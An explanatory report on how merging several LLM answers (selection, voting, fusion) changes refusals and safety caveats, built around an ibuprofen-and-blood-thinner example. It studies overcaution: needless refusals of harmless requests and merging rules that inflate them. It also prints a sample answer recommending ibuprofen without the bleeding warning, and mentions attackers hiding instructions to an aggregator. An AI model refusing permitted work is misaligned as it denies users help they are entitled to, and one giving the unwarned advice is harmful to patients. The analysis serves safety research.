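# What happens to refusals and safety caveats when candidate responses are merged

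## What does it mean to merge candidate responses?

In systems built on large language models, merging turns several answers to one request into a single final answer. The separate answers, called candidate responses, form a candidate pool and can come from repeated runs of one model or from several models. In a mixed pool, some candidates refuse the request or attach a warning while others simply comply. The merging step then determines how much of that caution reaches the user.

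Developers generate several answers because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a second or fifth attempt may be better than the first. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standard way to use extra computation on mathematics, translation and open-ended questions. Developers also use different models because their strengths differ. On a research question, one model may supply the dates, another the comparison and a third a caveat about an uncertain estimate (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*).

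Several companies and projects offered such merging as a ready-made feature in 2026. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) describes a feature from the AI search company Perplexity that runs a question on three models and has a separate model review the results. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, launched a similar tool in May (Thomas, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, 2026). In June, the open-source model-serving software vLLM added a version that returns one answer to the caller and can attach a record of what each model wrote (vLLM, *Beyond One Model*, 2026).

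### An example: ibuprofen and a blood thinner

A user who takes a blood thinner, say apixaban, asks whether ibuprofen is fine for back pain. Three candidates come back:

- Candidate A: "I can't advise on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist."
- Candidate B: "Ibuprofen relieves back pain, but with a blood thinner it raises your risk of serious bleeding. Don't take it unless your doctor agrees. You can take paracetamol."
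- Candidate C: "Yes, ibuprofen works well for back pain. Take it with food."

Candidate B is right. Britain's NHS tells patients on apixaban, in *Cautions with other medicines*, to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, and allows paracetamol. The official US label, the FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, carries a warning that stomach bleeding is more likely in people on blood thinners. The European Society of Cardiology reported on a Danish study of 51,794 people who took blood thinners after a blood clot. Internal bleeding was 2.09 times as likely while they also took an NSAID, the class of painkiller that includes ibuprofen, and 1.79 times as likely with ibuprofen itself. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a review, calls avoiding NSAIDs a cornerstone of prevention.

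So the question is harmless and has a public answer, yet a user who follows candidate C could come to harm.

### How the methods work

Selection returns one candidate unchanged, usually the one that a scoring model ranks highest. This is commonly called best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates. For a request *x* and a pool *Y*, the system returns the candidate *y* in *Y* with the highest score *S(y, x)*. The ibuprofen user would get A, B or C in full, depending on how much the score rewards a warning or penalizes a refusal.

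Voting selects the answer that the most candidates agree on. In mathematics, a system can easily do this by sampling many chains of reasoning and counting the final numbers. Free text has no final number to count, so *ModeX* (2026) extends the idea by clustering similar texts and taking the output from the largest cluster. The result can depend on what counts as similar. Grouping the ibuprofen candidates by whether they answer or refuse gives B and C the majority. Grouping them by whether they send the user to a professional gives A and B the majority. Grouping them by their advice on taking ibuprofen gives no majority, since A offers no advice, B advises against it and C recommends it.

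In fusion, a language model called the aggregator reads the candidates and writes a new answer. This answer is a function of the request and the whole pool, *F(x, Y)*, and need not match any candidate. An early version, *LLM-Blender* (2023), ranked the candidates and passed only the top few, for instance three, to a small model that fused them. In such a design, a low-ranked refusal would be dropped before fusion.

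*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced mixture-of-agents, a design that fuses responses in layers. Several models answer, further models rewrite those answers after reading all of them, and a last model writes the final one. At each layer, a model can drop a warning or put one back.

Unlike selection, fusion can return an answer better than any of the candidates. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), fused answers differed from the majority vote on 5–7% of questions, and on about 1% they were correct although every candidate was wrong. However, *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier findings that fused answers often amount to a copy of one input. An aggregator may therefore behave much like a selector on many requests, though it can still recombine, add or delete content on any of them.

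### The forms that caution takes

A cautious candidate can take several forms, and a merging step can treat each differently.

| Form | What the response does | Example for the ibuprofen question |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines and gives no reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines and explains why | "I can't advise on this, because the wrong painkiller can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners." |
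| Partial answer | Gives some of what the user asked for and withholds the rest | "Ibuprofen does relieve back pain. I can't judge whether it is safe with your medicine." |
| Answer with a safety caveat | Answers, with a warning, condition or limit that guards against harm | Candidate B |
| Hedge | Marks a claim as uncertain | "Ibuprofen may raise the risk of bleeding, though I'm not sure this applies to your blood thinner." |

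Hedges and safety caveats both qualify an answer, but a hedge concerns whether a claim is true, while a caveat concerns what happens if the user acts on the answer. Removing a hedge can improve an answer. The Danish team found a similar pattern of risk across five blood thinners, including apixaban and warfarin, so an aggregator that deleted "I'm not sure this applies" from the last row would leave the user better informed. Deleting the bleeding warning from candidate B would leave the user less informed.

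Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide refusals into a statement, which is a short stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale, which names the concern as illegality, physical harm or ethical risk. They fine-tuned models on safety examples that contained the statement, the rationale or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the statement caused many needless refusals and added little protection. Trained on both parts, the model complied with only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the XSTest test set, compared with 71% when trained on rationales alone. Training on rationales alone left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

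That experiment concerns training, but the same division applies to merging, because an aggregator can keep either part without the other. If it keeps the rationale and drops the statement, a refusal becomes something close to a safety caveat. If it keeps only the statement, the user learns that something is wrong but not what. Candidate A consists of a statement and a referral, and the reason that would justify them is in candidate B.

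Most refusals give an aggregator more usable content than candidate A does. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the replies. The models replied without complying in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, 6% cited the model's own rules, 1% cited a lack of ability, and 23% gave no reason. Bare refusals came mainly from older models and made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals. Across all models, 55% of refusals offered help with a different request, and 39% supplied a safer alternative.

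In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the caller received an error, which Li and colleagues call "a maximally bare refusal". Software may record such an error as a failed call and continue with the remaining candidates, so the most cautious response is excluded before the aggregator starts.

Researchers draw the lines between these forms differently. Li and colleagues would count candidate B as full compliance because it delivers what the user asked for. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) would label it a "partial refusal", its term for an answer that complies but includes a disclaimer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale from a direct answer to a complete shutdown, and its second step covers both limited compliance and a refusal with a safe alternative. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*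 (2026) sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Refusal rates from two studies are comparable only if both would classify a response like B the same way.

### What the merged answer can look like

From the ibuprofen pool an aggregator could write any of these:

- "Don't take ibuprofen with your blood thinner unless your doctor agrees, because it raises the risk of serious bleeding. You can take paracetamol. A pharmacist can tell you more." This keeps the caution, and joins B's warning to A's referral.
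- "Yes, ibuprofen works well for back pain. Take it with food." The caution is gone.
- "Ibuprofen works well for back pain. Take it with food. Paracetamol is another option, and a pharmacist can answer any questions." This mixes pieces of all three candidates.
- "I can't advise on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." The refusal has displaced both answers.

The mixed answer is the hardest to catch. It combines A's referral to a pharmacist with B's suggestion of paracetamol and reads as careful advice, but it omits the bleeding risk, which was the reason for both. An aggregator could also open with A's refusal and then give C's recommendation. Single models already produce such contradictions, which is why Li and colleagues classify a response by what it provides, regardless of what it says it will do.

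Few experiments have merged mixed pools of candidate responses and counted the refusals and warnings in the results. Much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as agent teams and summarization, and this report labels it as such throughout.

A related result bears on the bleeding warning, which only one of the three candidates contains. Wu and colleagues gave 100 research questions to three models, had a fourth merge the answers, and scored the results against detailed rubrics. When the fourth model merged the answers in one step, the results met 97.4% of the rubric points that all three candidates had met, 79.6% of those that two had met, and 43.7% of those that only one had met. Having the model analyse the candidates in writing before composing the answer raised the last figure to 51.1%, but generated about three times as much text. With either method, the merged answers met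 only about 2% of the points that no candidate had met.

These rubric points are mostly facts and explanations, and an aggregator may well preserve a medical warning more reliably than a date. Still, the pattern suggests that content found in only one candidate is at real risk of being dropped in fusion, and that an aggregator seldom adds what every candidate left out.

### Why both errors matter

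Over-refusal, also called false refusal, means refusing a harmless request. It typically happens when the request resembles a dangerous one. For example, one of Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models refused both "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" Such refusals make a model less useful and reduce users' trust.

Merging can go wrong on either question. If one candidate refuses to explain how to blow up a house and two explain it, a merged answer that includes the explanation loses a justified refusal. If one candidate refuses to answer the balloon question and the merged answer adopts that refusal, the whole system repeats one candidate's mistake.

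A merging rule that reduces one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that each of three candidates wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and wrongly answers 5% of harmful ones, independently of the others. A system that refuses whenever any candidate refuses would answer almost no harmful requests, but it would refuse about 14% of harmless ones, nearly three times the rate of a single model. A system that answers whenever any candidate answers would refuse almost no harmless requests but answer about 14% of harmful ones. Both the increase in one error and the reduction in the other are smaller when candidates make their mistakes on the same requests, as models with similar training may.

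Over-refusal has become rarer on the prompts researchers first used to measure it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran the classic test sets on six production models and found the sets close to saturated, so they now reveal few differences between models. But *AOR-Bench* (2026) found over-refusal in every audio-input model it tested, with average rates of 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 66.2% for Gemini-2.5.

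A system could make either error with the ibuprofen pool. If it returns candidate A, it withholds advice that the NHS gives on a public page, including that paracetamol is allowed. If it returns candidate C, it recommends, without warning, a drug that this user should not take without a doctor's agreement, according to the same page.

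## How often do candidates disagree about refusing, and how do voting and selection settle it?

A merging rule affects refusals only when some candidates refuse and others answer. This is common on risky requests, because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, and different models refuse different requests.

### Repeated samples from one model

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had responses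 with different labels.

Responses to the same prompt can have different labels and still all be cautious. Larsen's partial answers, for example, give limited information with caveats or warnings, so they are closer to refusals than to plain compliance. When Larsen grouped partial answers with refusals, the average share of prompts with conflicting labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Prompts in the 11.4% had at least one response that complied plainly and at least one that refused or answered partially.

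The fixed-temperature results come closest to a real candidate pool because they compare five responses from one model at one setting. The table shows the share of prompts that received more than one of the three labels.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
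| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Even with greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same response every time, small numerical differences on graphics processors change some responses. The judge also sometimes gave identical texts different labels. When developers raise the temperature to get more varied candidates, the candidates also disagree more often about refusing.

Responses to the same prompt disagreed most when the harm of the request was debatable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright-related prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliances. A request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliances.

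Larger commercial models also sometimes refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on another, though there is less data on them. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six production models, then rechecked about 4,500 refusals of prompts outside the harmful category by sending each prompt to the same model four more times. In 399 cases, or about 9%, the new replies were a mix of refusals and non-refusals. The number of mixed cases ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The count leaves out prompts that a model answered the first time, some of which it might have refused on another try.

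One prompt in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 when the researchers repeated the test later. Even at temperature 0, it refused on some runs and returned a score near 17 on others.

When models reason in writing before they answer, much of the disagreement about refusing arises during the reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five final responses from each chain. Responses from the same chain varied much less than responses from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined the outcome. Sampling five final responses from one chain therefore captures little of the model's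 uncertainty about refusing.

### Panels of different models

Using several models adds another source of disagreement, because their developers trained them to different standards. *FalseReject* (2025) compared which prompts seven models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused. These figures imply that the two models disagreed on about 44% of the prompts that at least one of them refused.

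Some pairs of models agree about when to refuse far more than others. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce fallacious arguments and measured how often each model refused each prompt. The refusal rates of the Claude and GPT models had a correlation of 0.68. For every other pair, the absolute correlation was below 0.13, so one model's refusal rate on a prompt was almost no help in predicting the other's.

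Some models differ widely in how often they answer the same questions. Jordan wrote 60 questions that each ask for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture, and kept only questions that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Each model then received each question ten times. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 3.7% of the time, Opus 5 29.3% and GPT-5.6 sol 58.8%. In a panel of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 sol, one model would therefore answer and the other would not at least 55% of the time.

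These splits do not always mean that one model has made a mistake. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined the requests on which leading models diverged most, including sensitive ones about biology, cybersecurity and mental health. Most were cases where the right behaviour is hard to define, so a merging rule applied to them chooses between two policies.

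### The chance of a mixed pool

A short formula shows how disagreement grows with the size of the pool. Let *p* be the chance that one sample refuses, and treat every response as either a refusal or an answer. If *N* samples are independent, they all refuse with probability p^N and all answer with probability (1 − p)^N. Every other pool is mixed, so the chance of a mixed pool is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

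If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, a pool of three samples contains both refusals and answers 27% of the time, a pool of five 41%, and a pool of ten 65%. Even at a refusal rate of 99%, about 5% of five-sample pools are mixed. A developer who tests one response at a time could therefore see a model that almost always refuses, while the merging step regularly receives at least one answer.

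For a panel of different models, the product of their refusal rates replaces p^N, and the product of their answer rates replaces (1 − p)^N. Three models that refuse a request 95%, 80% and 30% of the time disagree in 76.5% of pools.

### Counting refusals

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The 80% rate is realistic, since models tested by Li and colleagues complied, fully or in part, with 21% of harmful prompts. A system that draws five independent samples can apply several rules.

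| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample, no merging | 20% | 10% |
| Refuse if at least one of five refuses | 0.03% | 41% |
| Refuse if at least two of five refuse | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Majority vote | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Answer if at least one of five answers | 67% | 0.001% |

Each figure is the total probability of the pools that lead to the error. For example, if one refusal is enough to make the system refuse, it answers a harmful request only if all five samples comply, which has probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. It refuses a harmless request if at least one of the five samples refuses, which has probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

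Majority vote produces fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals than a single sample, because this model is right more often than wrong on both kinds of request. Refusing whenever at least two candidates refuse also reduces both errors, and it suits a developer who worries more about harmful answers than needless refusals. But majority vote does worse than a single sample on any request the model usually gets wrong. If the model refuses a particular harmful request only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five raises the chance of an answer from 60% to 68%.

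Developers who adopt majority voting have to decide whether partial answers count as answers or refusals, and on borderline requests that decision can settle the outcome. The copyrighted passage in Larsen's data drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliances. The vote is tied at 10 to 10 if partial answers count as answers, but favors refusal 17 to 3 if they count as refusals. The request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliances, so the system would answer by 17 to 3 under the first rule and refuse by 12 to 8 under the second.

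A vote on final answers can also drop refusals altogether. A system that counts only numerical answers ignores a response like "I can't help with that". *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* handled GPT-5.1 Chat's refusals this way, averaging only the runs that returned a score, and noted that the averages therefore understate the model's reluctance. If a merging system discards refusals before a majority vote, it will answer whenever a single candidate complies, even if most candidates refuse. In the example above, this would raise the share of harmful requests answered from 5.8% to 67%.

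Voting by textual similarity may have the opposite bias. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that, under greedy decoding, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals to one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". Answers to an open question vary far more. A clustering method such as ModeX could therefore group two refusals together, put three differently worded answers in separate clusters, and select a refusal. No experiment has tested this on pools that contain both refusals and answers.

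### What correlation changes

The table assumes that errors are independent across samples. If all five samples always agreed, every rule in the table would give the single-sample result of 20% and 10%. Real pools of samples fall between these two cases.

Most of the correlation comes from differences between prompts. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests on average does not have an 80% chance of refusing each one. It refuses some nearly always and answers others nearly always. Suppose it always refuses 75% of harmful requests, always answers 15%, and refuses the remaining 10% half the time. The average is still 80%, but the rules now differ much less:

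- If one refusal is enough to refuse, the system answers 15.3% of harmful requests.
- Under majority vote, it answers 20%.
- If one compliance is enough to answer, it answers 24.7%.

The strictest rule has lost most of its protection, and the loosest does far less damage. Voting doesn't help in this example, because requests that the model always answers still get answers.

Mixed pools are also rarer than the formula suggests because the refusal rate *p* varies between prompts. For repeated samples from one model, applying the formula to the average refusal rate therefore gives an upper limit. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.3% of Larsen's prompts on average, which would imply that 69% of five-sample pools are mixed. At temperature 1.0, Larsen found conflicting labels on 23.6% of prompts, even with partial answers counted as a separate label.

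Howard and colleagues' data show the same gap on a larger model. On prompts that Qwen3.8-27B refuses under greedy decoding, about 5% of single samples at temperature 1.0 failed to give a coherent refusal. If those failures were independent, ten samples would include an answer for about 40% of the prompts, but they did so for 14%.

The weakness therefore affects fewer prompts, but it can be severe on those. In Larsen's study, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one full compliance. For the median combination among those 454, a user would need to ask only twice, on average, to get an answer. When a model complies about half the time, a majority vote is about as likely to favor compliance as refusal.

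Larsen also simulated majority votes among a few of Llama's responses to each prompt and compared the results with the majority among all 20. A single response matched that majority on 92.5% of prompts, a vote of three on 95.1% and a vote of five on 96.3%. Voting makes the outcome somewhat more stable, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the outcome is right, because it uses the model's own majority as the reference.

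Repeated samples from one model can also be identical. Jordan compared pairs of repeated replies from GPT-5.6 sol at its provider's default settings and found that 23% of the pairs had identical text, so five calls to such a model count as fewer than five independent opinions. A panel of models whose refusals are only weakly related comes closer to independence, and voting across it helps as long as each model is right more often than wrong on the request.

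### Selection: the scoring model decides

In best-of-N selection, the number of refusals does not settle the matter. One refusal among eight candidates can win, and so can one compliance. Let *r* be the chance that a refusal gets the top score when the pool is mixed. The system then refuses with probability

p^N + r × (1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N)

If the scoring model always prefers refusals, *r* is 1 and the system refuses if any candidate does. If it always prefers answers, *r* is 0 and the system refuses only if every candidate does. Selection can therefore match either extreme in the table, often without the developer choosing it.

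With the same five samples and error rates as before, a scoring model that picks refusals and answers equally often from mixed pools does worse than a single sample on both kinds of error. The system answers 34% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, because one mistaken candidate has as much influence as four correct ones. To beat a single sample on both errors, the scoring model must pick a refusal in more than 70% of mixed pools on harmful requests and in fewer than 25% on harmless ones, so it has to judge the request as well as the quality of the writing.

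Existing scoring models differ widely in this respect. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had GPT-4o write five responses to each query:

- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer topic
- "partial compliance", meaning general information without usable detail
- full compliance

They then scored the responses with five reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and which developers often use for best-of-N. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, provided a sixth score.

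When the researchers added a malicious motive to a harmless-looking query, most reward models switched from preferring compliance to preferring direct or explained refusals. Selecting well among candidates requires this sensitivity to motive. On harmful-looking queries, however, the models' rankings differed. QRM-Gemma and tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Two systems with the same candidates but different reward models could therefore return opposite answers.

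The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four cautious styles, but in a study with 480 participants, it damaged users' positive impressions less than half as much as a direct refusal did. So selection with these reward models would tend to discard the cautious response that users mind least. However, partial compliance in this study was deliberately vague and never disclosed that anything was withheld. A reward model might score a partial answer higher if it stated its limits openly, as the one in the ibuprofen example does.

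Zheng and colleagues only scored responses, but Lee and Kondor (2026) built a system that selects among them in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They scored candidates with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, mostly to detect toxic, harmful or jailbreaking text, and transferred them to two other models without labelled examples from those models. Each target model wrote eight completions per prompt, and the system chose the one with the lowest risk score. It could also refuse if all eight scored above a threshold.

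| Target model | Harmful prompts answered, before | After selection | Benign prompts refused, before | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 39.5% | 19.8% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.8% | 58.4% | 0% | 5.0% |

Selection halved harmful compliance in Qwen-2.5-3B and reduced it by about a fifth in Mistral-7B. It also raised refusals of benign prompts in both models from almost none to about one in twenty. With a threshold that allowed refusals of up to 10% of benign prompts, harmful compliance fell further, to 13.0% in Qwen and 47.8% in Mistral.

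If Mistral-7B's eight completions were independent and selection always chose a refusal when one was available, the selected completion would comply with a harmful prompt only about 9% of the time. It actually complied 58% of the time. Either many pools contained no refusal, or the probes gave a harmful answer a lower risk score than a refusal. The published rates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A different model or an outright refusal rule would address pools without a refusal, while a better score would address misranked refusals.

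A merging system can also return none of the candidates. Consensus sampling, for example, returns an answer only when enough models rate it as plausible.

### Protecting refusals before sampling

In Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, the system determines whether to refuse before it draws any samples. The method relies on the observation that the first few words of a model's greedy response usually show whether it will refuse. As the model generates this response, the system compares the opening with a list of known refusal phrases. If the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples normally at high temperature. If the text still matches when the response ends, the system returns it as the refusal.

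The researchers tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. At temperature 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the models' greedy refusals on average, and the gated method preserved 98.3%. The gate had a larger effect on whole pools of samples. Without it, ten samples included at least one coherent answer for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused greedily, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with it. The gate added 2% to 4% to the typical response time, and at least 98.1% of the prompts that a model did not refuse greedily still went through ordinary sampling.

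Howard and colleagues did not merge the samples, but their gate would directly affect merging. When it detects a refusal, every candidate from that model is the same refusal, so the pool is no longer mixed. In effect, the greedy response decides whether the model refuses, instead of a vote. This avoids the 41% over-refusal rate of a rule that refuses if any one of five samples does, because further samples cannot trigger a refusal.

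The method also keeps every error in the greedy response. It doesn't protect against a greedy response that complies with a harmful request, and it preserves needless refusals as well as justified ones. If a model's greedy reply to the ibuprofen question were candidate A's "I can't advise on combining medicines", all of its candidates would repeat that sentence. An aggregator could then get the bleeding risk only from another model's response.

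## What does an aggregator do with refusals among its inputs?

In fusion, the aggregator writes its own answer, so neither a count nor a score decides whether that answer refuses. One refusal among five candidates may turn the whole answer into a refusal, reduce to a warning within it, or not appear at all. The outcome depends on the aggregator's instructions, which responses it receives, and how its training leads it to respond to the request.

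### The instructions

The prompts that three research teams published between 2024 and 2026 give an aggregator little guidance on this point. None of them mentions refusals.

Wang and colleagues asked the aggregators in their mixture-of-agents system to combine the candidates into "a single, high-quality response". They warned that some of the information might be "biased or incorrect" and asked for a refined, accurate and comprehensive reply. The prompt didn't mention safety. A refusal is hardly comprehensive, so this wording probably makes the aggregators less likely to keep one. The default system has three layers, so a refusal from the first would have to be kept through two rewrites to reach the final response.

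Wang and colleagues also graded the final answers for harmlessness, one of the 12 skills that the FLASK benchmark scores separately. They charted the result but did not list harmlessness among the skills on which the system beat GPT-4o or its own final aggregator working alone. Even a high score would not show whether refusals had survived, because most ordinary questions have harmless answers that no model would refuse to give.

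Khairi and colleagues, at the research group Cohere Labs, gave more explicit instructions in October 2025 for their method, FusioN. Their aggregator works in two steps:

1. It compares the candidates' content, language quality and "responsibility", and writes a short account of each one's strengths and weaknesses.
2. It writes a new answer that combines the best aspects and avoids the weaknesses. The answer should respond adequately to the request and convey accurate information "in a responsible and ethical way".

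The prompt ends with an instruction to analyse the candidates, "discarding any unsafe or unethical generations". In preliminary experiments, Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the aggregator to discard the worst parts of the candidates as well as use the best. They did not tune the prompt further, and they used the same English text for every task and language.

With a mixed pool, the effect of the discard instruction depends on the request. If the request is harmful, discarding the unsafe candidates removes the ones that comply and leaves only refusals. There is nothing unsafe to discard when the request is harmless and the answers are sound, and a needless refusal will probably count as a weakness. In the ibuprofen example, an aggregator that followed the instruction well would discard candidate C, which recommends the drug without a warning, and build its answer on candidate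 B. All of this requires the aggregator to judge the request correctly. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would treat the refusal as the weak candidate and edit the harmful answers into a better one.

Khairi and colleagues suggest two further protections. A developer could add a constitution (a written set of principles) to the prompt, and could also filter the pool before fusion to keep unsafe text from reaching the aggregator. Their proposed filter would remove "unsafe or lowest-quality samples", but these two criteria could conflict. A safety filter removes harmful answers and leaves refusals, while a quality filter might remove a one-line refusal first.

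Khairi and colleagues suggest both protections but did not test adversarial inputs, such as a candidate in which an attacker has hidden instructions to the aggregator. They expect fusion to be more vulnerable to such attacks than selection.

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach for a family of models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work. They kept the phrase about a "responsible and ethical way" but dropped the instruction to discard unsafe candidates. They also dropped the written comparison, so the aggregator produces the fused answer immediately. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with research questions, a written analysis before the answer helped preserve points that only one candidate had made, so removing that step may make the aggregator more likely to drop a lone refusal or warning.

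Chen and colleagues forbid the aggregator to mention the candidates, because phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" otherwise appeared in the output. The answer must read as if the aggregator had received the request directly, so it cannot tell a user that a candidate declined to answer. It can still give the reason for the refusal, but only as its own.

Two other choices could help preserve a refusal's content. Both of Chen and colleagues' prompts include the full conversation, with the system prompt that contains the developer's standing instructions, so the aggregator receives the same safety rules as the candidates. One prompt also includes the candidates' reasoning. A candidate that ends with "I can't help with that" may have considered the risk of bleeding before refusing, and an aggregator given this reasoning could recover the warning. The other prompt, which Chen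 and colleagues use for legal-reasoning tasks, includes only the final answers.

Justified refusals can be ordinary in legal work. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a model is told to draft part of an argument based on a court case that a later decision has overruled. The correct response is to decline or to explain why the case is unusable. Suppose two candidates draft the passage and a third declines. An aggregator told to combine the strengths of all three could easily produce a polished version of the passage, unless it recognizes that the third candidate's objection makes the other two useless.

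### Where the words of a fused answer come from

Khairi and colleagues traced the text of fused answers back to the candidates. A program assigned each character of the answer to the candidate with the longest matching string and marked characters without a match as the aggregator's own. In tests on 50 prompts in each of three languages, the aggregator's own text made up only 6% to 16% of the answer when five candidates came from a single model, depending on the model and the language. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so the candidates' real contribution may be larger.

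An aggregator that works this way builds most of its answer from text in the candidate responses. It can reuse whole paragraphs from a detailed reply, but a bare refusal is a single sentence that contradicts the other candidates. This suggests that it would often drop bare refusals, although Khairi and colleagues did not track refusals separately.

They also found that the aggregator drew slightly more on the first two candidates than on later ones, even though the system shuffled the candidates for every prompt. A refusal's influence could therefore depend a little on where the shuffle places it. They found no sign that the aggregator favored its own writing. When they removed its answer from a panel of five models, it drew most on the model that had previously come second. If that holds for refusals, an aggregator that also contributes a candidate gives its own refusal no special weight.

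The aggregator's size mattered more. On difficult open-ended prompts, fusion worked poorly with a 4-billion-parameter aggregator and kept improving up to 111 billion parameters. Small models did better when they only rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and the system returned the highest-rated one. But the rating criteria include clarity and useful information, not safety. A bare refusal contains little useful information, so it would probably get a low rating whether the request was harmful or harmless.

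### What reaches the aggregator in deployed systems

Commercial and open-source tools add steps around the aggregator, and a refusal can drop out at several of them. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router*, a documentation page, describes this sequence:

1. The calling model, which handles the user's request, decides whether to consult a panel. A developer can also make the consultation compulsory.
2. Up to eight models, three by default, answer in parallel. They can search the web.
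3. A judge model compares the answers without merging them. It reports consensus, contradictions, partial coverage, unique insights and blind spots.
4. The calling model uses this analysis to write the final answer.

According to a later version of OpenRouter's documentation, the calling model also receives the panel's original responses. It therefore has access to any refusal that the judge's analysis leaves out. The model can also refuse at the first step, in which case the tool never creates a candidate pool.

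None of the judge's five headings is designed for refusals. In the ibuprofen example, candidates B and C agree that the drug relieves back pain, so the judge could report that as consensus. Candidate B's warning might appear as a contradiction with candidate C or as a unique insight. Candidate A recommends a pharmacist but makes no claim about ibuprofen, so it contributes little under any heading. OpenRouter treats consensus as higher-confidence information, but here the consensus would be true and still omit candidate B's warning, which matters most to the user.

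vLLM's version uses the same five headings, followed by a separate step that writes the answer. Developers can set different panels and error rules for different kinds of request. They can also apply safety rules before any panel model runs, which avoids leaving the whole decision to the aggregator.

OpenRouter's tool still reports success if at least one panel model answers, and it lists the models that failed with the reasons, according to the OpenRouter documentation. In vLLM's version, a developer can choose "skip", which continues without the failed model and records the failure, or "fail", which stops the system.

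Neither OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* page nor vLLM's announcement gives a rule for handling refusals or explains whether a response blocked by a safety filter counts as a failure. A model that writes "I can't help with that" has returned a normal response, so the aggregator would presumably receive it with the others. When a filter blocks a response, the result can instead be an error, as sometimes happened to Li and colleagues, who sent their prompts through OpenRouter.

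If a fusion tool treats a safety block like any other error, its error-handling setting determines what happens next. Suppose a filter blocks one of three panel models and the other two comply. With "skip", the aggregator receives only the two compliant answers, with no sign of disagreement. With "fail", the block stops the whole request, as a network fault would. A developer who wants a block to count as a vote for refusal would have to distinguish it from other errors.

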